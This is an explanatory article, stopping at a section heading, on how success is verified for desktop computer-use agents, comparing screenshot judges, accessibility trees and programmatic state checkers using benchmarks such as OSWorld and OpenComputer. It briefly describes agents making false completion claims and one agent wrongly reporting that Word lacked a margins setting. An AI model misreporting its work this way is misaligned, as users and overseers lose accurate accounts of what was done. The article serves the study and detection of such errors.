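# Judging desktop computer-use agents from screenshots: how success is verified when the screen exposes little structure

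## What has to be judged when an agent finishes a desktop task

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, reading the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Because it needs only an application's window, the same agent can work in a spreadsheet, a mail client or a company's old accounting package. A person or program then has to judge whether the agent did what the user asked. This is difficult on the desktop because some of the most important results, such as whether a file was saved to disk, may leave little or no trace on the screen.

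*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use judgments of whether an agent succeeded to evaluate agents, choose examples for training data and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A failed attempt that is wrongly judged a success can therefore be used to train the next agent.

### The loop and what it leaves behind

The agent works in a loop. It starts with an instruction in ordinary language and a screenshot of the whole screen. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, chooses an action, such as a click at pixel (300, 540) or the key combination Ctrl+C. The harness, the software that connects the model to the computer, carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and passes it to the model, which chooses again. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a limit on steps. *OSWORLD*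 (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the limit at 15 steps. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast agents work, allowed up to 500 batches of actions in some experiments.

Screenshots capture the screen only at certain moments, so one taken too soon can miss the effect of an action. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the usual delay between an action and the next screenshot is roughly 2 to 3 seconds, which happens to give applications time to react. They also built a faster connection that cut the delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds. On that connection, an agent opened a Save As dialog, but the first screenshot didn't show it. The dialog appeared in the next one, 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between. If the agent had stopped at the first screenshot, its record would have ended before its last action took effect.

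When an agent stops, it leaves behind a trajectory and the final state of the machine. The trajectory contains the screenshots, the actions and, if the harness keeps it, the agent's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the trajectory the "transcript" and the final state the "outcome". In its example of a flight-booking agent, the transcript may end with the agent announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. An agent makes a false completion claim when it says it finished a task that it did not finish.

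Logged actions need some of the same caution as the agent's closing message, because they record what the model requested, which may differ from what the machine received. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this with an application that recorded every key and click it received. When the model asked to press F5 or Page Down, one harness typed the key's name as text. Another released the Ctrl key before the click in a Ctrl-click. So a Ctrl+S in the log is good evidence that the agent tried to save, but weaker evidence that the file was saved.

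### A task and its verifier

Aggarwal and colleagues define a task as a tuple of four things, (E, s₀, p, V). E is the environment, such as a virtual machine with certain programs on it, s₀ is its starting state, and p is the instruction. V is a verification function that takes the trajectory τ and the machine's final state s₁ and returns a score, r = V(τ, s₁). A verifier is anything that fills the role of V, whether a program, a model or a person.

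Under this definition, the verifier may use information that the agent could not see. In the experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues, every agent works from screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the verifier varies by benchmark. Some benchmarks use task-specific programs to examine the machine, and another uses a vision-language model to compare the recorded trajectory with a visual checklist. It is fair to give the verifier more access than the agent. The agent works from pixels so that it can use any software, while the verifier usually runs on a test machine whose owners can open every file. Outside the laboratory, the verifier may lack that access and have only the recording.

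Most of the evidence about verifying desktop agents concerns OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It has 369 tasks on a Linux machine with real programs, including Chrome, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP, and 101 of the tasks involve more than one application. Thirty are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to say so. Each task has its own starting set-up and its own script that checks the machine after the agent stops. In one task, for example, the agent must save the open web page as a PDF on the desktop, and the script shown in OSWorld's documentation compares that PDF with one made from the same web address. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that only the final state counts, so an agent isn't penalized for reaching it by an odd route. Most of the tasks would take a person a few minutes. The project allows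 runs of 361 tasks, which leave out eight that depend on Google Drive. It released a major round of repairs as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 and a new version, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026, so scores from different years may come from rather different tests.

### One cell, saved and unsaved

In a simple example task, a file called budget.xlsx is open in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, and cell B7 contains 400. The user writes, "Change B7 to 450 and save the file."

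The agent clicks on B7, types 450 and presses Enter. It then either saves the file in Calc with Ctrl+S or leaves it unsaved. In both cases it reports that it is done, and the final screen shows a spreadsheet with 450 in B7. The screens can look so similar because an application draws what it holds in memory, which is separate from the file on disk. Apple's developer documentation makes the same distinction for macOS, describing a document as an object in memory that can read its data from a file and write it back.

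In a screenshot of about two million pixels, only a few small details show whether a LibreOffice document has unsaved changes. LibreOffice's *Document Modification* help page describes a red icon on the status bar that marks them. The save button in the toolbar also changes its look, and the window title may carry a mark. None of these signs is entirely dependable. In a discussion on LibreOffice's bug tracker, contributors observed that the title shows nothing for a document that has never been saved, and that one of the program's alternative layouts may hide the toolbar button. The plainest sign, the text "The document has been modified", is in a tooltip, which a screenshot captures only if the mouse pointer happens to be on the icon.

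The accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements that the operating system keeps for screen readers and similar tools, would give the content of B7 as exact text. This removes the risk of misreading the digits, but the text is 450 in both endings. To tell them apart, a verifier needs a property that reflects the unsaved change, and whether one is available depends on the application. Xie and colleagues warn that developers are not guaranteed to provide clear and meaningful descriptions. On macOS, Apple's *isDocumentEdited* is a true-or-false value that indicates whether a document has unsaved changes, but it belongs to the application's own code, so a verifier outside the application needs some way to read it.

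A program that reads budget.xlsx from the disk can tell the two endings apart, because it finds 450 after the first and 400 after the second. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction in their rules of evidence, where a screen can support a finding about visible text and a file read can check whether that text persisted. But the file would also contain 400 if the agent had never touched the spreadsheet, so a verifier that reads only the file cannot distinguish an agent that forgot the last step from one that did nothing.

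The result can also depend on when the script reads the file. Some OSWorld tasks include a clean-up step after the agent stops, which may save the open file so that the script has something to read. In the budget task, if the agent had not saved the file, this step would save it before the check began, and the agent would get credit for a step it left out. That may be reasonable when the instruction only asks for a change to the cell, but here the user also asked for the file to be saved.

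### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels come from human reviewers or from a benchmark's own checker. The hypothetical counts below describe a verifier that judged 100 attempts, 40 of which had actually succeeded.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
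| Attempt succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Attempt failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The 12 failed attempts that the verifier accepted are false positives. The unsaved spreadsheet would be one of them if the verifier checked only B7. The 4 successful attempts that it rejected are false negatives.

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted, 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepted, 12 of 60, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, 84%.

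Accuracy can mislead when successes and failures are unequal in number. A verifier that rejected every attempt would be right on 60 of these 100. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true successes (90%) and the accuracy on true failures (80%), which gives 85% here and exactly 50% for any constant verdict. Sun and colleagues tested a vision-language model as judge on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific desktop software on which their agent succeeded in only 23.7% of 169 attempts. The judge's accuracy was 71.6%, lower than the 76.3% it would have scored by calling every attempt a failure. But its balanced accuracy, computed from the same results, is about 68%, so it did distinguish successes from failures better than a constant verdict would.

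Cohen's kappa instead measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table, the verifier accepts 48% of attempts and the reference labels mark 40% as successes. Two unrelated judges with those rates would both say "success" in 0.48 × 0.40 = 19.2% of cases and both say "failure" in 0.52 × 0.60 = 31.2%, so they would agree 50.4% of the time by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the largest possible gain over chance: (0.84 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504), or about 0.68. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. People can do much better than 0.68 when the question is clear. Three reviewers working with Aggarwal and colleagues independently decided which OSWorld tasks need a live internet service, and even the pair that agreed least matched on 98.1% of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.939.

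A verifier's errors also change the agent's measured score. The verifier in the table credits the agent with 48 successes instead of 40. If its error rates stay the same and it judges a weak agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, it will accept 9 real successes and 18 failures. It will report a 27% success rate, though only a third of the attempts it accepted succeeded. For a strong agent with 90 real successes, it will report 83%. It therefore overstates the weak agent's score, understates the strong one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 56. Real error rates probably vary between agents, since a capable agent may fail in subtler ways than a weak one.

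Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on what the verdict is for. *CANDID* (2026), which describes controls for agents that run on a local machine, includes a verifier that decides whether an agent may stop. Its prompt requires evidence that a save or an export was committed and says "Prefer false negatives over false positives." A false negative there causes some extra work, while a false positive could leave the user with an unsaved file. Sun and colleagues also lean towards false negatives when verdicts are used to select training data. Their verifier can abstain, and an abstention counts as a failure, which lowers recall without letting in more bad examples. Someone who wants an unbiased estimate of how often an agent succeeds has less reason to favour either error.

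### Three views of verification

Researchers disagree about what kind of verifier to trust. Some think the judge should be a program, called a state checker, that reads files, databases or application settings after the attempt and compares them with what the instruction requires. Others think a vision-language model can judge from the recorded screenshots, often together with the action log. Such a screenshot judge needs no script written for each task. A third view is that the verifier should investigate, choosing what to inspect in the recording or on the machine before it gives a verdict. The verifier of Sun and colleagues works this way, as does the evaluator in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which can retrieve selected steps of an attempt and examine the live machine.

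## Why a desktop screen is harder to read than a web page

A verifier for a web task can usually read the page as text. The browser turns the page's HTML into the document object model, or DOM, a tree in which every heading, link and form field is a node with its own text and attributes. A script can query this tree for the number of items in a shopping basket or the text a user typed into a field. Desktop programs share no such format. Each one draws its windows with whatever toolkit its developers chose, and the operating system can display them without any record of which pixels make up a button. Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) add in *UI-Vision*, a benchmark of desktop interfaces, that the desktop has no standard counterpart to Selenium and Playwright, tools that let scripts operate and inspect websites.

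The closest substitute is the accessibility tree, which screen readers use to read the screen aloud to blind users. Windows provides one through UI Automation, macOS through its Accessibility API, and Linux through AT-SPI (Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface).

The accessibility tree resembles the DOM, but a desktop program has to supply it separately from what it draws. A browser draws the page from the DOM, so the DOM exists even if the page's developer never thought about accessibility. On the desktop, standard buttons and menus usually supply their own descriptions automatically, but developers who draw their own controls have to write the descriptions and keep them current. If they don't, the control still looks right and responds to the mouse, even though its description is missing or out of date.

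The DOM can be incomplete too. An online drawing program may draw everything on a single canvas element, so the DOM contains the canvas but none of the shapes on it. On an ordinary page of text and forms, though, the DOM already includes the structure.

### One checkbox in three forms

Suppose a settings page has a ticked checkbox with the label "Keep a backup copy". On the web, the HTML behind it might be:

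```
<input type="checkbox" id="backup">
<label for="backup">Keep a backup copy</label>
```

A script can follow a label's `for` attribute to its checkbox, then read the box's `checked` property, which is true or false. It has to read the live property because the HTML text gives only the box's state when the page loaded.

A desktop program on macOS might describe the same control with a node like this one, in simplified form:

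```
role: AXCheckBox     name: Keep a backup copy
value: 1             enabled: true
position: 412, 318   size: 28 × 28
```

The value 1 means the box is ticked. The equivalent in Windows UI Automation is a toggle state of "On", and on Linux the AT-SPI node has "checked" among its states.

In a screenshot, a ticked checkbox is a small square with a few contrasting pixels inside it and some letter shapes to its right. Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Screen2AX*, a study of macOS interfaces, that the checkboxes in their screenshots had a median area of about 800 square pixels, which would be roughly 0.04% of a 1920 by 1080 screen. Nothing in the image links the square to the words, so the reader must infer the link from how close together they are. The reader must also decide whether a pale box is disabled or just part of a pale colour scheme.

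### An accessibility property as evidence

The value 1 is direct evidence that the box is ticked, so a verifier doesn't need to interpret an image. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a set of tools for desktop agents built around this kind of evidence. After each action that should change something, the agent reads the interface again to see whether a checkbox is now selected, a field has a new value, a dialog has closed or a list has gained an item. If the new reading is inconclusive, the software records that instead of treating the step as confirmed. A screenshot provides less evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that the word "Send" may be visible when nothing shows whether it belongs to an enabled button.

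Programmed checks can use the accessibility tree as well as files and databases. Some of OSWorld's scripts fetch the tree after the agent stops and check whether the agent reached the right part of the interface.

However, the property describes the control, which may show a change the program has not yet applied. In many settings windows, ticking a box has no effect until the user presses OK, and Cancel discards the change. While the window is open, the tree gives the ticked box a value of 1 whether or not the agent later presses OK. Once the window closes, the checkbox usually disappears from the tree, so the verifier has to reopen the window or find the setting on disk, much as it had to read the spreadsheet file to learn whether the agent had saved it.

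### How the tree goes wrong

Muryn and colleagues print part of the tree for a small macOS timer app. The app's window is 1600 by 1400 pixels, and the tree includes a "Close" button 296 pixels above the window's top edge, where no user could see it. A verifier that looked for a "Close" button to check whether a dialog was still open could easily get the wrong answer. A button with a chart icon has the description "bar-chart-2", which looks more like an image file name than a description of what the button does.

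Muryn and colleagues sort other common faults into types. A pop-up may leave the controls beneath it marked as visible, or stay in the tree after it has disappeared from the screen. A developer may build a button out of a generic component such as a table cell, which gives it the wrong role. Layout glitches can make a control's recorded position differ from where it appears. Some visible controls have no node in the tree. Liu and colleagues also describe controls that have a role but no name, custom views with one large container and no useful children, and listed actions that don't work reliably.

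*ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that gathered training data for agents on several operating systems, reports that some built-in macOS utilities, chiefly System Settings, draw controls in private layers that have no corresponding accessibility tree. A verifier checking whether a system setting has changed may therefore find that the control it needs is missing from the tree. The project filled these gaps with OmniParser, a vision program that marks likely controls on a screenshot.

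Desktop screens are also harder to read because they contain so many elements. In Muryn and colleagues' data, a typical macOS screen has 192 elements in a tree seven levels deep, compared with about 22 elements and three levels on a phone. When an agent used Liu and colleagues' tools to schedule a meeting in Zoom, one reading of the interface contained 412 elements, and another, with the date picker open, contained 468. Each reading took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds, long enough for a dialog to open or close before the reading finished.

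Xie and colleagues found that a raw tree in OSWorld could run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They therefore removed most elements and kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the rest. This is enough for an agent to work out where to click, but it leaves out each element's state, so the shortened tree could show a judge that a checkbox exists but not whether it is ticked.

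The clean-up in *ScaleCUA* was also designed for clicking. It keeps only nodes with interactive roles, such as buttons and text fields, and drops boxes two pixels or less in width or height. This removes plain text such as "Export failed", which might be the most important thing on the screen for a verifier. Verifiers probably need their own filters or access to the full tree.

### How many programs have a usable tree

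Muryn and colleagues assessed 99 popular free macOS applications and a random sample of 452 others. For each application, people viewed a screenshot overlaid with the boxes from its accessibility tree and judged how well the two matched.

| macOS applications | No usable tree | Partial tree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 popular | 17.7% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
| 452 random | 32.7% | 37.8% | 29.4% |

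The introduction to the same paper gives different figures for the random sample, in which 40% of applications have no support, 27% have partial support and 33% have full support. In both sets of figures, at most about a third of the applications have a full tree.

A "full" tree had to contain every element on the screen, in the right place and in sensible groups. This standard is strict, since a verifier may need only one control, which a partial tree might well include. But the reviewers didn't check the elements' descriptions, so an application could pass even if half its buttons had no useful label. Muryn and colleagues call their percentages optimistic for this reason. The figures also apply only to macOS, and results for Windows and Linux programs may differ in either direction.

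*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), a larger and more recent study of phones, examined more than 17 million interface elements in two sets of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. Among elements that need a written description because they show no text of their own, 17.74% had one in Rico, a collection from 2017, and 57.27% had one in AndroidControl, from 2024. The two collections contain different kinds of apps, so the difference doesn't show that Android apps improved by that much. Neither percentage can be used as an estimate for the desktop.

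Two details of the Android study suggest things to check on desktops. Input controls, such as text fields and switches, had descriptions least often in both collections (2.20% and 27.21%), although a verifier would often need to read their contents. A field with no name may still expose its value, but the verifier must still identify the field. In AndroidControl, among tappable graphics without text, those people used in the recorded tasks had descriptions 9 percentage points more often than the others on the same screens. If desktop benchmarks have a similar bias, agents and verifiers that rely on the tree will do better in tests than they would on the rest of the interface.

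### What has to come from the pixels

When the accessibility tree is missing or wrong, a verifier has to recover the structure from the screenshot. It must find where each control begins and ends, match labels to boxes, work out which window is in front, and tell whether each control is enabled or selected.

Muryn and colleagues tried to automate much of this. Their system, Screen2AX, uses one vision model to find the controls in a screenshot, another to describe controls that have no text, and a third to arrange everything into a tree. The detector located 65.4% of the controls closely enough to count as correct. It did worse on programs with unusual designs, such as Photoshop. In one case, the text-recognition software read a Bluetooth icon as an asterisk.

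Even these imperfect trees were more useful than the ones built into macOS. Muryn and colleagues gave GPT-4 a command and a tree, without the screenshot, and asked which element to click. GPT-4 chose correctly in 33.7% of cases with the reconstructed trees and 16.9% with the built-in ones. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the comparison still shows how poor the built-in trees were. However, checkboxes and radio buttons were often hard to distinguish from other buttons, so Screen2AX puts them all into one category. Its tree can help an agent find a checkbox, but a verifier would need more information to tell whether the box is ticked.

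Most of the evidence on how well models read desktop pixels comes from grounding tests, in which a model receives a screenshot and an instruction and must point to the right control. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests grounding in professional software such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of each program took screenshots during their normal work, mostly on displays larger than 1920 by 1080, and marked the target for each instruction. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications on three operating systems. An answer is correct if the chosen point falls inside the target.

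The test's targets cover 0.07% of the screenshot on average, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot test, which used cropped images. On a 4K display, 0.07% is a square about 76 pixels wide. When the test came out in 2025, the best model found 18.9% of the targets, and GPT-4o found 0.8%. The best model found 28.1% of text targets but only 4.0% of icons. Professional programs have many icons that rarely appear in the web data models learn from, and the programs' makers often assume that users already know them.

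Overlapping windows also caused mistakes. In one case, the instruction was to delete a file or folder, and the correct button was in an open file manager. A simple zooming method chose a file tab in a code editor behind it, because zooming in around a bad first guess had left the correct button out of view. A search method that used GPT-4o to suggest where to look found the button, and raised the overall score on the benchmark to 48.1%.

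Nayak and colleagues built UI-Vision from 83 open-source desktop programs and 450 recorded demonstrations. Each of the 5,479 questions in its grounding test identifies a control by its name, its function ("Save the current document or data"), or its position relative to something else, such as the item directly above the Exit button. In 2025 the best model, UI-TARS-72B, scored 25.5% overall and less than 15% on the questions about relative position.

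In UI-Vision, models were less accurate when screens were crowded or targets were small. They did worst on creative programs such as Blender and GIMP, whose screens had an average of 112 labelled elements, with an average area of 418 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. They did best on entertainment programs such as VLC, which had fewer and larger elements. Nayak and colleagues found that screenshot resolution mattered little in itself. This fits with the results of Li and colleagues if the main difficulty is small controls with many similar elements around them, and a high-resolution display simply makes room for more such controls.

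Those 2025 scores have since been surpassed. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) cites a ScreenSpot-Pro score of 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and *GroundAnything* (2026) lists the same model at 93.17%. GroundCascade itself, which combines smaller models that specialize in interfaces, reached 85.33% on the same benchmark. Its best version scored 72.28% on UI-Vision, so that benchmark leaves more room for improvement. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar gap for UI-Venus-2-9B, a specialist model that scored 73.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 53.2% on UI-Vision.

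GroundCascade's method also gives some idea of when to trust a reading of the screen. A model points to the target in the full screenshot, then again in an enlarged crop around that point. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and 1% of its height, the system accepts the second. Otherwise it consults another model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the first model's second point was wrong 9.8% of the time when its two points were that close, and 40.3% of the time when they weren't.

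Enlarging the image corrected 184 of the first model's mistakes but made 42 correct answers wrong, because cropping can remove the toolbar or panel that identifies a control. A screenshot judge that zooms in to read a small icon presumably faces the same trade-off.

### Whether strong models still need the tree

OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) provided the first broad comparison of these inputs on the desktop. Agents received a shortened accessibility tree, a screenshot, or both. The table shows the share of the 369 tasks that each agent completed.

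| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tree only) / GPT-4V | 12.24% | 5.26% | 12.17% |
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not listed | 2.42% | 4.41% |

The tree more than doubled the scores of the OpenAI models, and adding a screenshot to it did not raise them further. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the three results differ by only about two tasks, too little to show which input is best. Xie and colleagues also drew numbered boxes from the tree onto the screenshot, so the model could name a number instead of a coordinate. GPT-4V scored 11.77% this way, but GPT-4o fell to 4.59%. Xie and colleagues suspected that crowded screens caused such results, because a spreadsheet can have a box around every cell.

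Even then, Xie and colleagues expected screenshots alone to be the best choice in the long run. Many programs have poor trees, and reading a tree gives the model a lot more text to process. Progress since 2024 supports their view. In *Seg2Click* (2026), increasing a model from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters helped most with the smallest targets. Accuracy rose by 13.9 percentage points for targets covering at most 0.01% of the screenshot, but by only 4.6 points for those covering more than 0.1%. Scale therefore seems to reduce the weakness on small controls. With GPT-6 Astra above 92% on ScreenSpot-Pro, an agent may gain little from a tree that is wrong or incomplete in most applications.

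Models still perform unevenly when they work from pixels. On *PointerBench* (2026), a newer test of precise pointing, Claude Fable 5 led with an average of 83.2%. The three strongest models scored 97.6% to 98.8% on the Sheets subset, but only 53.4% to 69.6% on the Text subset. Gemini 3.7 Flash officially scored 3.1%, mainly because it answered in the wrong coordinate system, so a low score on such a test doesn't always mean that a model misread the screen.

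Even a high score on ScreenSpot-Pro or UI-Vision's grounding test shows only that a model can locate controls. A verifier has to judge whether a box is ticked, a button is greyed out or a number is correct, which these tests don't measure. A model could point to the Save button every time and still misjudge whether it was active. An accessibility property gives this kind of information exactly, but only if the program exposes the property and keeps it up to date.

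Liu and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent of the OSWorld comparison. They gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, their tools for reading and operating the interface, and its success rate on a set of macOS tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about 10 percentage points on tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility data, and 5.6 points where they didn't. But the tools also recognize text in screenshots and carry out actions differently, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the accessibility tree.

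Liu and colleagues also tested four agents on 96 tasks, and all four improved by 2 to 11 points. Those results are harder to interpret because the baseline score came from one way of running the agent, while the score with the new tools took the best result for each task from three ways, including the baseline. The second score could therefore never be lower than the first. An agent with an even chance of completing a task would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, even if the tools made no difference. Liu and colleagues describe the best-of-three score as an upper bound.

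Agents still make mistakes when they have both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to an agent on their own Windows computers over three weeks. The agent, which used GPT-5, received both inputs at each step and fully completed 52.5% of the commands. In about a quarter of the unsuccessful attempts, it tried to use controls that didn't exist or were somewhere else. In about a fifth, it failed to find an option behind another menu or tab.

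One command was to set custom margins in Microsoft Word. The agent didn't find the setting and wrongly reported that Word had no such option. A verifier that read only the agent's last screenshot and tree might have missed the error, because the setting was in a dialog that the agent never opened.

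## The case for checking files and application state

People who favour state checkers treat success as a fact about the machine, such as the number saved in budget.xlsx. They think a program should read that fact directly, regardless of what the screen shows or the agent reports.

A program also gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same final state, and when it rejects an attempt, anyone can look up which condition failed. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model offers less assurance on both counts. The model's verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt, and it may accept a result that looks plausible in the screenshots but is wrong inside the application.

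A third advantage is that an agent can reach the correct result by any method, as in OSWorld. Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, which Xie and colleagues criticize for penalizing other correct solutions. Wei and colleagues used the same checks to compare agents that click with an agent that types commands. On 343 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 73.0% of the time through the graphical interface and 67.2% through the command line, where it took less than a quarter as long per task. A judge that relied on screenshots would have had little evidence for assessing the command-line runs.

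### One OSWorld check from start to finish

Every OSWorld task is a text file with named fields. In one example, the user asks to save a web page as a PDF with the default filename and no margins.

The `config` field lists the steps that prepare the machine. The first starts Chrome with a debugging port, a channel through which other programs can inspect and control the browser. The second forwards that port so that the test software can reach it, and the third opens the page, a blog post about AI agents. Then the agent takes over. When it stops, the harness turns to the `evaluator` field, which has three main parts:

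```
func:      compare_pdfs
result:    vm_file       (the PDF at a set path on the desktop)
expected:  pdf_from_url  (a reference PDF of the same page)
```

The types `vm_file` and `pdf_from_url` each call a "getter", a function that fetches material for the check. The getter for `vm_file` copies the agent's file out of the virtual machine, and the one for `pdf_from_url` makes a reference PDF from the web address. The function `compare_pdfs` then compares the two files and returns a score. OSWorld scores run from 0 to 1, and some checks give partial credit.

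These lines determine how strict the check is. The path includes the default filename, so the getter won't find a PDF that the agent saved under another name or in another folder. But the evaluator has no separate condition for the margins, so they affect the score only if they change the result of `compare_pdfs`. A comparison of the text alone would accept a PDF with ordinary margins. The reference also depends on a live page, and the task file lists the chance of a change as "medium" because the blogger might edit her post.

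A spreadsheet task in the same benchmark shows how exact a check can be. The user wants three pivot tables under a heading in bold white text on blue. After the agent stops, the harness brings the Calc window to the front, presses Ctrl+S and waits half a second. It then opens the saved workbook, compares the pivot tables' fields with those in a reference file, and reads the heading's text, weight and colours from cell A1. The blue must be exactly 0000FF, which a person looking at the screen could only estimate.

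For the thirty impossible tasks, the function, `infeasible`, contains no comparison at all, so the score does depend on what the agent says.

### Where each application keeps its state

Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for the 369 tasks, largely because every program stores its state differently.

| Application | What OSWorld's checks read |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | Saved spreadsheets, documents and slides |
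| Thunderbird | Settings and data in the profile folder, and the accessibility tree |
| VLC | Its web interface, configuration file, output files and the accessibility tree |
| Chrome | The running browser, through the debugging port |
| VS Code | Edited files, the settings file and a purpose-built extension |
| GIMP | Saved images and the configuration file |

Some of these checks require workarounds. To check stored mail accounts in Thunderbird, the scripts use an open-source tool that decrypts them. For tasks that involve composing an email, the script reads the text from the message window's accessibility tree before the email goes out. Checking VS Code requires an extension that Xie and colleagues wrote and installed on the test machine.

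### OpenComputer's verifiers

OpenComputer, which Wei and colleagues released in May 2026, has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. A coding agent writes one verifier for each application, rather than a new script for each task. Each verifier is a set of commands, 17.7 on average, that look up specific facts, such as whether a given tag exists in a photo library. A task then needs only a list of commands to run and their expected results, with an average of 6.9 such checks per task.

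The coding agent first lists what it can inspect in the application and finds the most reliable channel for each item. For a browser, this is often the debugging port. Many programs keep settings and history in SQLite databases, which a script can query directly. LibreOffice has a programming interface called UNO, and some Linux programs respond to queries over D-Bus, a system for exchanging messages between programs. The verifier can also read the accessibility tree or open saved files.

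The choice of channel can change the verdict. In the budget example, a program that uses UNO will get 450 even if the agent never saved, because UNO accesses the open document rather than the file. OpenComputer's harness also attempts a final save in applications where saving matters, so it can hide an agent's failure to save, as OSWorld's clean-up step can.

Before using a verifier, the coding agent tests it on the real application. The tests include states that should pass and states that should fail, realistic documents, and common faults such as a missing file or an application that isn't running. If a command returns a wrong or unusable result, the agent fixes the command and tests it again.

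A task's score is the number of checks passed divided by the total, and the agent fully succeeds only if it passes every check. In one task, the agent must create three nested collections in Zotero, a program for organizing references. The listed checks test whether each of the three collections exists, whether the second is inside the first, and whether the third is inside the second. If these were the only checks, an agent that created all three side by side would score 3 out of 5.

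### Repairing a checker after a disagreement

Tests written in advance can't cover everything that happens when an agent uses the software, so Wei and colleagues added a second stage. For each application, they generate about 15 fairly easy tasks, have a strong agent attempt them, and keep the recording and the final state. A language model judges each criterion from the recording, and the state checker judges it from the final state. Where they disagree, the system determines whether the checker was wrong. If so, it rewrites the checker and reruns it on the same final state, for up to three rounds.

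In one case, the agent had to import three images into darktable, a photo-management program, tag them all "batch_processed", and rate them one, three and five stars. The model judged all ten criteria satisfied, but the checker rejected the four that concerned the tag. It had queried a database called library.db for the list of tags, which the current version of darktable keeps in data.db. The query failed because the table didn't exist in library.db, and the checker treated the error as proof that the tag was missing. Once the system corrected the query, the checker accepted all ten criteria.

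Wei and colleagues ran this procedure on 450 tasks. In 159 of them, the checker and the model disagreed on at least one criterion, and in 76 the system traced a disagreement to an error in the checker. The system repaired 68 of the 76, including 47 in the first round.

Checking programs can be corrected with the kind of model they are meant to improve on because the two tend to make different mistakes. For example, a wrong database name in a checker doesn't affect a model that can see the tag on the screen. But if both make the same mistake, they agree and the procedure finds nothing. The procedure could also rewrite a correct checker to match the model's error. Overall, the repairs seem to have helped, since the checkers' agreement with human reviewers on a separate comparison rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

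### Checkers and a model judge against human reviewers

For that comparison, Wei and colleagues had people judge completed attempts at 120 tasks. They then scored the same attempts with the repaired checkers and with a model judge, using the same checklists. The model judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then scored each item from the screenshots of those steps, and could call up more. It could therefore look for evidence somewhat as an investigating verifier does, but only within the recording.

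| Agreement with human reviewers | State checkers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |

A gap of 5 percentage points on single items grows to 15 points on whole tasks because one wrong item can change the verdict on a task. The 15-point gap is too large to put down to chance in a sample of this size, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (roughly 88% to 97% for the checkers and 71% to 86% for the model judge).

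Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which the model judge did worse. One is a crowded window, where an important mistake may look tiny. In their example, the agent should have entered "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks almost right, especially if the grid lines are thin or the screenshot has lost resolution, but a program that reads the workbook can detect that one cell is filled and the next is empty. Similar problems arise when an agent formats the wrong selection or edits a field in a partly collapsed panel.

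The other kind involves work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, which is common in developer tools and in Blender, a 3D graphics program. A screenshot captures only the lines visible at that moment, so the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view. Nothing on screen shows that an output file is missing, but a checker can look for the file directly.

Some features of the study favour the checkers. The tasks come from a benchmark designed around what programs can inspect, and the model judge had no access to the machine. The results don't separate false positives from false negatives, although both illustrated cases are failures that could be mistaken for successes. The human labels may also contain mistakes. The reviewers received recordings of the attempts, and if they had nothing else, the checker may have been right in some of the seven disagreements. The study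 is good evidence that, on tasks a program can check, a tested checker beats a model that has only a recording, but it doesn't show which is better on other tasks.

### Results that a program can't settle

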